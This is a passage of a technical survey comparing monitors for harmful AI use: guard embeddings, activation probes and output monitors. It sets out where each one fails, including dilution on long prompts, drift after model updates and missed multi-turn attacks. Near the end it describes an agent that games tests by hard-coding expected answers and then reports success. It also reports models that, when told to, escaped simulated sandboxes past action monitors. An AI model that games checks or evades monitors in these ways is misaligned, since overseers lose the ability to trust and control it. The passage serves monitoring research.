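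A general pre-trained model hasn't had this kind of training and probably keeps more distinctions, but most of them concern subject, style or names. The Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its normal spread and then weights them all equally, so a change that matters for safety can get lost among many that don't. On the benchmark of Feng and colleagues, the combined monitor had an average recall of 44.8% with the guard's embeddings and at most 40.0% with a pre-trained model's. Collapse is therefore a reason to expect blind spots in the guard's embeddings, but it doesn't justify choosing general-purpose ones instead.

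### When the encoder changes

The mean, the covariance and the threshold all depend on one fixed *encoder*, the network that turns text into a vector. Suppose an update to the guard reverses the sign of the second coordinate in the two-coordinate example. If the final classifier's weight on that coordinate also changes sign, every guard score stays the same. But normal conversations now spread out along the line that B lies on, and the old detector flags about 31% of them instead of 1%.

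That failure would at least be obvious. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, describe one that is harder to notice. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and computed last-token embeddings with two general-purpose Qwen models. They scaled each vector to length 1, trained a logistic regression on 7,000 comments to detect toxicity and tested it on 2,000. AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90.

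They then kept the classifier fixed and altered the test embeddings to simulate a model update. In one test, they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and scaled the vector back to length 1. With σ below 0.01, AUROC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028, AUROC was 0.4975, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored average confidence without labelled data would see only a modest drop. The classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. This can happen because a logistic regression's confidence depends on how far its weighted sum is from zero, and noise can flip the sign of that sum without bringing it closer to zero.

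The drift was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe σ = 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1 degree. But noise of that size in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. The embedding itself has length 1, so the noise turns it by about 31 degrees. Even σ = 0.01, which did little damage, turns it by about 17 degrees.

They also report AUROC near chance after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because the change should add nearly the same amount to every score and leave the ranking, and therefore AUROC, almost unchanged. They conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe comments harder to separate, but their instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and their base model had 0.6 billion, so the difference could come from model size.

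Sahoo and colleagues did not test a guard model or a real update, and they list the size of drift in real updates as an open question. Their experiment shows that a classifier can stay confident after embedding drift has made its predictions unreliable, but not that ordinary updates cause this much drift. They recommend retraining such classifiers at every model update, so a monitor on guard embeddings would be retrained whenever the guard is updated, not when the policy model is.

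Embeddings can also change while the guard's weights stay the same. Many guards take a policy as input before the conversation, so editing that policy can change every embedding. Lenin and colleagues found that, in a small two-layer test model, the same example got different vectors depending on which example preceded it in a packed training sequence.

An operator can catch such changes by regularly running a fixed set of conversations through the guard and comparing the vectors with stored copies. Before switching to a new guard, the operator has to recompute the reference embeddings, refit the mean and covariance, and set a new threshold. This requires keeping the text of the reference conversations as well as their vectors. To handle new kinds of harmless traffic, the operator can add examples to the detector's reference data without changing the encoder, as Feng and colleagues did with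 Swahili.

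## The case for the policy model's activations

A guard model is trained almost entirely to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones. The policy model has to answer the user, so its training rewards distinguishing anything that should change the answer, including whether a function call failed. It computes its activations whether or not anyone monitors them, so an operator can read the internal representation of a much larger model than the guard for almost no extra computation. However, the resulting monitor is specific to that model.

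### A linear probe

Let hₜ be the activation vector of token t at one chosen layer, in a conversation of T tokens. The simplest probe, as Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write it, averages the vectors and takes a weighted sum:

z = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ,

s = w·z + b.

Here w has one weight per coordinate, and the probe turns s into a probability of harm just as a guard does in its final step. The builder fits w and b to labelled conversations but leaves the policy model unchanged, whereas a guard's developers also train the network that produces the vector. A linear probe therefore works only if the policy model already places harmful and harmless conversations on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

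Oldfield and colleagues relax this requirement by adding products of coordinates to the sum. They compute the extra terms only when the linear score is close to the decision boundary, so easy cases need little extra computation. For some models and categories of harmful prompt, this raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe.

### Finding a short passage in a long conversation

Averaging the vectors and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores. A short harmful passage therefore has little effect on the score of a long prompt, just as it has little effect on average perplexity. Suppose ordinary tokens score −1 and a harmful passage contains 100 tokens that score +10. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, just on the harmful side. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 the prompt would score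 without the harmful passage.

An *attention probe* learns which tokens to count. In its simplest form,

s = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ),

where the learned vector q sets how much weight a token gets and v sets what it contributes. The weights add up to 1, so dilution returns in very long inputs. If q·h is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for ordinary ones, each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight. A hundred of them hold 60% of the weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, but only 1.6% in one of 900,000.

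A probe can avoid dilution by keeping the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, as a windowed perplexity filter does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, instead keep the highest value of a moving average that gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous average, so the latest four tokens hold 94% of the weight. As with perplexity, though, taking a maximum raises more false alarms on longer inputs.

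Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures both weaknesses. The team trained probes on short prompts to detect cyber misuse from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
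|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token for each of several learned scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last row shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts after training on them. But the activations of the long prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The windowed attention probe performed almost as well without that expense, and the team selected it for further experiments. Each window carries information from text outside it, because each activation depends on all the preceding text as well as on its own token.

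The selected probe missed 26.3% of attacks whose purpose emerged over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The probe's error across all the tests was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. These overall error figures give heavy weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary traffic.

A *recurrent* probe carries a memory through the conversation. In November 2026 Alfano and colleagues, at the AI developer Reflection AI, described one called the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors the company's Beam model. It compresses each token's 5,120 activations at one layer into 64 features, then updates a memory of 128 numbers:

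mₜ = (1 − gₜ) mₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ.

The probe computes the candidate cₜ and the gate gₜ from the current token's features, with a separate gate between 0 and 1 for each number it stores. A gate near 0 keeps the old value, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the candidate. A moving average discounts older tokens at a fixed rate, but this probe can learn to retain an early statement of purpose and give little weight to routine code. The computation per token stays constant as the conversation grows. This is also true of an attention probe, which can store its numerator and denominator as running sums and add each new token's contribution to them.

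### What the operator pays and what they get

Alfano and colleagues estimate that the Iris probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. Beam uses 23 billion of its parameters on each token, which takes roughly 46 billion operations, so the probe adds about 0.0015%. Running a second language model adds far more computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the overhead of screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 25%.

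Serving the probe reduces output more than its arithmetic suggests. With 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared one of them. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, the figure in Alfano and colleagues' abstract. But five processors then produce slightly less than four did without the probe, so output per processor falls by about 20%. Sharing gives more output per processor unless several copies of the model can use the same extra processor.

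A probe can also score every token before it reaches the user, using activations the policy model already computes, so the operator can stop a response mid-sentence. A language model used as a monitor has to process the conversation again for each new verdict.

The remaining argument is that the probe reads how the policy model represents the request. The activations are computed from the text and add no information to it, so any advantage must come from making that information easier to use. For example, a guard that cannot decode a cipher cannot tell whether a request written in it is harmful, but a policy model that answers the request must have recovered its meaning somewhere in its layers. A probe fitted to ordinary requests may still not detect that meaning.

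Gao tested whether activations help a monitor that already has the text. To detect high-stakes requests, the text monitor used word statistics. To predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5%, adding activations raised recall from 37.8% to 64.2% for detecting high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for predicting refusals. Activations didn't help with agents exposed to hidden instructions, where the text monitor caught two of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt and the combined monitor caught one.

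The first gain is over word statistics, a weak baseline, so it is little evidence that activations would beat a competent text monitor. The second is more persuasive, but it concerns refusals, and the policy model's activations should be most useful for predicting what the model itself is about to do. Comparisons with language models provide better evidence about detecting harm in the request.

### The Iris Cyber Probe against text monitors

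Alfano and colleagues trained the Iris probe on 52,387 conversations, mostly long sessions in which an agent uses tools. About half came from deployment, a third from an automated attacker that the company built, and the rest from outside vendors. A language model divided the conversations into *chunks*, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then labelled each chunk by working through a fixed graph of questions about the company's cyber policy. If uncertain answers could lead to different verdicts, the chunk got no label. This produced just over a million labelled chunks.

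The team used 6,282 other sessions to compare the probe with three language models that judged each chunk from the text. It set every monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set, then repeated the test with a 1% limit. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, the text monitor that caught the most harmful chunks at the 5% limit.

| | Iris probe | Kimi K3 |
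|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, 1% setting | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The first row shows the main result, the probe's 20-point lead. The second shows that part of this lead comes from the probe flagging chunks more readily, but that doesn't explain all of it. The team also computed a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled to the same range as an ordinary AUROC. On chunks, the probe scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781.

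Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks came from sessions that contained a harmful chunk. It flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in those sessions, but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions. When the team read some of the flagged chunks labelled harmless in the harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful, so the labelling model had probably missed them.

At the 5% setting, the two monitors identify harmful sessions almost equally well. An operator who sends whole sessions to a reviewer would gain little accuracy from the probe at that setting, but would still save the cost of running Kimi K3. The probe's lead matters more to an operator who wants to interrupt a session at the harmful step and let the rest proceed, or who can tolerate very few false alarms.

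Much of the probe's ability to locate harm comes from training on labeled chunks. A similar probe trained with only one label per session had a much lower partial AUROC on requests (0.641, down from 0.900) but a slightly higher score on whole sessions (0.958, up from 0.947). Memory also helped the probe locate harm. Without it, a probe that scored each token separately caught 83.3% of harmful chunks, though it still caught 92.7% of harmful sessions.

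Other tests favoured the text monitors. On 1,000 isolated harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about cybersecurity, the probe had the highest overall AUROC, at 0.962. But all three language models did better at false positive rates below 10%, with partial AUROCs of 0.877 to 0.893, compared with 0.867 for the probe. These differences are small for a test of this size. The monitors differed more at the thresholds from the 1% setting, where the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%.

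The three language models that monitored text also raised fewer false alarms than the probe. Out of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, they flagged none, one and three, while the probe flagged 18 at the 5% setting. The language models judged each session as a whole, with thresholds set for that purpose, whereas the probe could raise a false alarm at any token in sessions of up to a million tokens.

A more basic limitation is that Alfano and colleagues trained the probe specifically for cyber misuse, while the general-purpose language models had only a prompt describing the policy, one call per chunk and a low reasoning setting. The same labelling procedure also produced the training and test labels, so the probe could learn that procedure's quirks from a million examples. The study shows that a specialised probe can beat general language models at this job, but measuring how much of the lead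 comes from the activations would require fine-tuning a text classifier on the same chunks.

### Probes and classifiers with the same training data

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic made that kind of comparison for prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained probes and separate classifiers on the same 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The classifiers were fine-tuned language models of several sizes from the same family as the policy model. The harmful test prompts included some disguised in ways absent from the training data, and about 2,500 that people had written to attack other Anthropic models. They scored every method by an AUROC that emphasises false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

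A probe on averaged activations did worse than the smallest classifier, which needs 0.6% of the policy model's computation. With the moving average, the probe's performance fell between that of classifiers that need 2% and 9%. The team also tried appending a question about whether the prompt was harmful and probing the last token. This worked about as well as the moving average, but processing the question added roughly 3% to the policy model's computation.

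The strongest low-compute method retrained a copy of the policy model's last layer and left the earlier layers unchanged. This classifier performed slightly better than a separate one that needs 25% of the policy model's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put its computation at 4.25% of the policy model's, an illustrative figure because the model's design is confidential. On validation prompts like those in training, it did worse than fully trained classifiers with similar test results. The team thinks building on a larger model helped it handle unfamiliar prompts.

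This comparison is probably the best evidence that the policy model's representation is worth reading, because every method had the same labels. A probe with one more trained layer also did much better than a linear probe, which shows that a weighted sum of the activations misses useful information. However, the comparison covered only prompts, and none of the attackers knew about the probes.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also gave probes and fine-tuned language models the same training data. They wanted to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not anyone meant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The team tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations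 about mental health and agents' use of tools.

The attention probe had about the same AUROC as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used roughly a millionth of the compute. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. Both figures may be too high, because the team removed conversations that GPT-4o classified as ambiguous.

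The same pattern appeared on Alfano and colleagues' isolated requests, where a probe ranked them well overall but did worse when false alarms had to be rare. Developers therefore often use a probe to select which conversations a language model should check.

More relevant training data can close part of the gap. Adding just 32 labelled examples of the kind of traffic the probe would be tested on improved it significantly. With enough of these examples, the probe outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. These gains apply to traffic that the operator has already seen and labelled, not to unexpected traffic.

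### Testing on datasets the probe has never seen

Researchers usually shuffle several datasets together, train on one part and test on the rest. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows how much this can exaggerate a probe's ability to detect malicious prompts. He combined about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, hidden instructions and ordinary business emails. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When he left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the combined AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

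The likely cause is that a probe can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. If every email in the training data is harmless, a probe can learn to treat email formatting as a sign that a prompt is benign, and then miss instructions that an attacker hides in an email. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from raw activations, and it was right 89% of the time. He tried several standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets, but none closed the gap.

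Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores, since each removed dataset is scored by a differently trained probe and the probes' scores may not share a scale. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on comparing scores between probes, also fell by 1 to 25 points.

In the Iris study, Alfano and colleagues ran a similar test with a much larger probe. When they trained it only on sessions from their automated attacker, its partial AUROC on chunks was 0.937 for new sessions from the same source and 0.698 for sessions from deployment and vendors. Training on a similar number of chunks from all the sources raised the score for deployment and vendor sessions to 0.836 and barely changed the score for attacker sessions. Smaller changes within one source reduced performance only slightly. For example, a probe trained on simulated tools worked almost as well on sessions in which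 the tools really ran.

Thresholds can also fail to transfer. In Gao's test of agents exposed to hidden instructions, thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20.0% for the text monitor on new tasks, so the problem isn't specific to activations. Shortcuts aren't specific to activations either. Lenin and colleagues suspected that their guard had learned to recognise which model wrote a response.

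Which attacks a monitor catches also depends on what its builders trained it for. In Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, the security company where Fomin works compared his probe with Llama Guard 3. At thresholds where the probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts and the guard flagged 3.0%, they caught these shares of attacks:

| Kind of attack | Probe | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 64.7% | 97.4% |
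| Jailbreaks | 59.5% | 28.9% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 53.1% | 27.4% |

Zenity Labs also asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each prompt was malicious. The prompted model caught 85.2% of direct harmful requests but only 7.1% of instructions hidden in emails, code or tables. Zenity Labs says that a probe on the same model's activations did better in every category, but its own figures for direct harmful requests contradict this. The results for hidden instructions show that a model's activations can contain information that is missing from its answers, although the probe also had the advantage of labelled examples.

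### When the policy model changes

A probe, like a detector on guard embeddings, depends on its network staying fixed. If an update rotates the direction that separates harmful from harmless conversations by 60 degrees, the distance between the two groups along the old direction halves, even if a new probe could still separate them well.

Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports how often this happens with common updates. He trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, private information and requests that call for refusal. He then updated the models without retraining the probes. Some updates used *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes less memory to run. Others used *LoRA*, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights,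 or *QLoRA*, which does the same to a quantised model.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | 0.8% to 3.3% of probes | None |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, aims to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and it seems to leave most of the model's internal geometry unchanged too. How much the updates damaged a probe depended heavily on what it detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57.1% of the probes for private information, but for only 7.9% of those for refusal. Performance at a usable threshold can also fall more than the change in AUROC suggests. For the probes that detected harmful requests, the median loss was 0.024 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

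The information usually survived the updates, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, where a repair meant recovering half the lost AUROC or getting above 0.70. That criterion is lenient, but the probes for harmful requests reached about 0.955, slightly above their original AUROC.

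To use this method, an operator has to keep the old model or collect its activations before retiring it. The study covers only two small models and light fine-tuning. A provider's next major model may have a different number of layers and coordinates, in which case the old probe's weights won't fit.

The labelled conversations remain useful after such a change. To train the Iris probe, Alfano and colleagues ran all the recorded text through Beam, including sessions that other models had produced. A probe trained on DeepSeek's sessions scored 0.897 on Beam's, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's own. A developer with a large stock of labelled text can therefore run it through each new model and train a new probe without relabelling it. This takes computation and new testing, and someone who has the probe but not the data can't do it.

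### Moving a probe between models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to avoid retraining by describing each activation in terms that don't depend on a model's own coordinates. They choose a fixed set of *anchors*, which are example prompts a₁ to aₖ, and run them through both models. They then replace the activation vector g(x) of a new input with its angle to each anchor's vector:

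R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ))].

The result has k numbers regardless of model size. If one model's activations were a rotated or rescaled copy of another's, every angle would be the same and a probe trained on R(x) would transfer perfectly. Real models aren't exact copies, so the method relies on different models arranging examples in broadly similar ways. Bakker and Louizos let g(x) combine the activations of all the layers, so they don't have to match layers between models.

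They tested this on six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For safety monitoring, the probe predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would classify the model's response as unsafe. On the BeaverTails dataset, an ordinary probe trained on the target model had an AUROC of 0.965, and a probe trained on the target's angles had 0.949. A probe trained on a different model's angles, with no labels from the target, had 0.864. On Toxic-chat, the three figures were 0.886, 0.875 and 0.836. When they moved ordinary probes between two models whose activation vectors have the same length, the probes did no better than chance, so using the angles does improve transfer.

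The source probe transferred less reliably to model families that were not used to choose it. On Toxic-chat, AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo 3 7B, 0.726 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS 20B. AUROC was lower on BeaverTails for all three, but those estimates are very uncertain because the models rarely gave unsafe answers. Transfer reduced recall at a 10% false positive rate more than it reduced AUROC, and a deployed monitor would need a far lower false positive rate.

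A probe can fail to transfer even when the new model has the relevant information. Bakker and Louizos tested probes that predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. Probes transferred to GPT-OSS scored 0.524, close to chance, but probes trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785. To find out whether a new model has the information, an operator needs labelled examples from that model, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

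The method looks more useful when an operator updates a model that the probe already fits. When Bakker and Louizos quantised two Qwen models or fine-tuned them with LoRA and QLoRA, probes on the angles kept more of their performance than ordinary probes did. The operator could use such a probe to keep monitoring after an update while training and testing a replacement.

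## The case for the policy model's outputs

Unlike a probe, a monitor that reads the policy model's responses can usually stay in place when that model changes. It also watches the words the model shows people and the commands it runs, which are how the model affects the world. An internal state that changes neither does no damage.

A reviewer can also read a flagged response and decide whether the alarm was right, but can't do that with a list of 5,120 activations. An output monitor also doesn't have to detect the cause of a failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, and its *Technical primer* (2026) includes honest mistakes among the things that monitoring should catch. If an agent deletes the wrong database by accident, a probe trained on malicious requests may not flag it, but the delete command appears in the output.

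Outputs include three different kinds of signal. Probabilities over tokens or listed options are numbers, so an operator can run statistical tests on them directly. Response text and actions go to users and other computers. Visible reasoning, also called *chain of thought*, is the working that many models write before they answer or act.

### Testing a classifier's answers

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) begins with a classifier that reads chest X-rays. For months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, then in 5% one week in January. The classifier is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. *Black-box shift detection* applies this reasoning by running a two-sample test on the classifier's outputs for old and new inputs.

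The method's guarantee assumes *label shift*, in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. Let y be the true class and ŷ the predicted one, with p for the old distribution and q for the new. A fixed classifier then makes each kind of error at its old rate, so

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y).

If the matrix of rates p(ŷ | y) is invertible, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of classes does.

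Suppose a shop's policy model sorts messages into "urgent" and "routine". It marks 90% of urgent messages and 5% of routine ones as urgent. If a share r of messages is urgent, the model marks 0.05 + 0.85r of all messages as urgent, which is 5.85% when r is 1%. If that figure rises to 9.25%, r must have risen to 5%. The shop can work this out without labelling any new messages. This works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as its answers depend on the class. If it marked half of both kinds as urgent, the figure would be 50% whatever the value of r.

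The estimate of r depends on this assumption. The figure would also reach 9.25% if r stayed at 1% and a new kind of routine message raised the false positive rate to 8.4%. The test would correctly report a shift, but the estimate of r would be wrong. The test can also miss two changes that cancel out. If r rose to 5% while routine messages became easier to recognise, lowering the false positive rate to 1.4%, the model would still mark 5.85% of messages as urgent.

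In return, the operator can work with far fewer numbers. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the number of classes and samples, but not on the size of the input. On images of handwritten digits, their test beat a test on the pixels themselves and nearly matched one that used the true labels.

### What *Failing Loudly* measured

In *Failing Loudly*, first posted in 2018, Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on shifts that break its assumption. They used two sets of small images, MNIST (greyscale digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, made adversarial changes, or removed images of one class. They applied most of these shifts at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned.

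They compared the raw pixels with several shorter descriptions of each image. *Principal components* are the directions in which the images vary most, and a *random projection* takes random weighted sums of the pixels. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it, and they used one with trained weights and one with random weights. The last description was the ten class probabilities from a trained classifier. They ran a KS test on each number separately and divided the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Averaged over all the shifts, these were the detection rates:

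| Representation | Numbers per image | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 or 3,072 | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 32 | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | 32 | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Autoencoder, random weights | 32 | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Autoencoder, trained | 32 | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Class probabilities | 10 | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

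With ten probabilities, each test can use a significance level of 0.5%, compared with 0.0016% for 3,072 pixel values. But having fewer values to test can't fully explain the classifier's lead, because cutting the pixels to 32 principal components made no difference at 100 or 1,000 images. The classifier's training probably accounts for much of the lead.

That lead also depends on the test. When Rabanser and colleagues applied MMD to all the numbers jointly, class probabilities detected 50% of shifts with 1,000 images, fewer than raw pixels (55%) or the autoencoder with random weights (61%). One possible reason is that a confident classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the distance between two images mostly reflects whether they got the same class and barely changes when confidence drops slightly. A KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can pick up small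 changes.

The shift that best fits the theory was one of the hardest to detect. When the team removed images of one digit or object, tests on class probabilities detected the change in 7% of trials with 200 images, barely above the 5% expected by chance, and in 70% with 10,000. Even removing every image of one of ten classes moves the class distribution by only about ten percentage points, so the difference in predictions that the theorem guarantees can be small.

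An alarm may also have no practical importance. The tests flagged a difference between MNIST's own training and test images, in which the sixes are drawn slightly differently, but the team checked and found that this didn't harm the classifier.

### Larger images and a single number

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ResNet50, a standard network, KS tests on the class probabilities had an AUROC of 0.87 for windows of 50 images and 1.00 for windows of 1,000, compared with 0.81 and 0.86 for the same tests on the network's internal embeddings. The embeddings did better with windows of ten images. With MMD they also did better at 50 images, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.73 for the class probabilities. The result from *Failing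 Loudly* therefore holds on a harder collection, including its dependence on which test is used.

Their own method reduces each image to one number, the entropy of its class probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. They use normal images to derive ten confidence thresholds and, for each, a lower bound on the share of normal images that should pass it. If too few images in a new window pass, the monitor raises an alarm. The method reached an AUROC of 0.95 with 50 images. Because the monitor stores only the thresholds and bounds, a check takes about half a millisecond, compared with 95 seconds for KS tests against a million reference images.

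But the method counts only drops in confidence, so it would miss a shift that left the network's confidence unchanged or raised it. This may happen when a language model falls back on a stock sentence, as the BBC summariser did.

### What equal probabilities hide

Suppose the shop's model now sorts messages into refund, repair and other. One customer writes that a pair of shoes arrived torn. Another makes the same complaint and also asks for the previous customer's address. The model gives both messages probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, since both are mainly about a refund.

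If last week's messages were all of the first kind and 30% of this week's are of the second, the distribution of text has shifted by 0.3 in total variation distance. But every message in both weeks produces the same three numbers, so no test on those numbers can detect the change, however many messages it uses.

A language model's full list of next-token probabilities loses much less information. The model computes the list by multiplying its final vector by a matrix with one row per token, then normalising. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a vector of 5,000 numbers, generally only one vector could have produced a given list. The list therefore holds about as much information as the final activations for that token, but it has 100,000 entries. To reduce it to a few dimensions, the operator has to keep only a summary, such as the entropy or the largest few probabilities, and quite different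 messages can then look the same again.

### From image classes to language

Rabanser and colleagues left language as an open question, and two differences give good reason to doubt that their results carry over. An image classifier's outputs correspond to the classes whose mix may be changing, but a next-token distribution doesn't correspond to kinds of response, since the word "I" can begin a refusal, an apology or a story. Each distribution after the first also depends on the tokens the model has already sampled.

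Single responses are hard to compare because, as *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) points out, each is one draw from a distribution, so two responses can differ even when nothing has changed. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time before an update and 20% of the time after it. By the standard formula, an operator needs about 200 responses from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

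Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test for this problem. They give the same prompts to an original model and its current version, and a separate scorer rates each response from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. The test then works like a gambler who bets that the two sets of scores differ. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, for each prompt, multiplies that wealth by

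1 + φ(b) − φ(b′),

where b and b′ are the two scores and φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to make the wealth grow. If the model hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1 whatever φ has learned, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the model has changed, φ can learn how. At a steady growth of 1% per prompt, the wealth passes 20 after about 300 prompts and the test reports a change. An operator can look at the result after every prompt and still keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, which isn't true of an ordinary test repeated many times.

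Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 responses, the test detected even the Llama 3 8B versions closest to the original in almost 80% of trials. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

A regulator could run this test through an API. Both versions of the model receive the same prompts, so a difference in scores points to a change in the model. But in live traffic, toxicity can also rise because users have started asking for different things, and a test on the scores alone can't separate the two causes. The test is also limited to what the scorer measures, so it might miss a model that had begun to write insecure code but was no more toxic than before.

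### Reading responses and actions

A monitor that reads the response avoids much of this loss. In the shop example, the second customer's purpose would become clear as soon as the policy model wrote out the address. Some responses, such as the riddles, look harmless without the prompt, which is an argument for reading the two together.

The main drawback is delay, if the operator holds responses back until the monitor has read them. At 50 tokens per second, a user waits 12 seconds to see the first word of a 600-token response.

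For agents, the delay can matter much less, because a command does nothing until a computer runs it. In the billing session, a monitor could read the command to overwrite the accounting database while the data was still intact. This works best when the harm lies in one recognisable action, and less well when an agent spreads it over many steps that each look routine.

A response can also look correct when the process behind it was wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It can then truthfully report that all the tests pass. An assistant that wrongly says it saved a file may use the same words as one that did save it. To catch either case, a monitor must see the code, the result of the function call or the model's reasoning as well as the final message.

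Monitors that read only actions also seem to be getting less effective. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (environments meant to restrict what an agent can reach), recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier ones. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study. Because AISI told the models to escape, these results show what the models can do, not how often they would do it unprompted.

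### Visible reasoning

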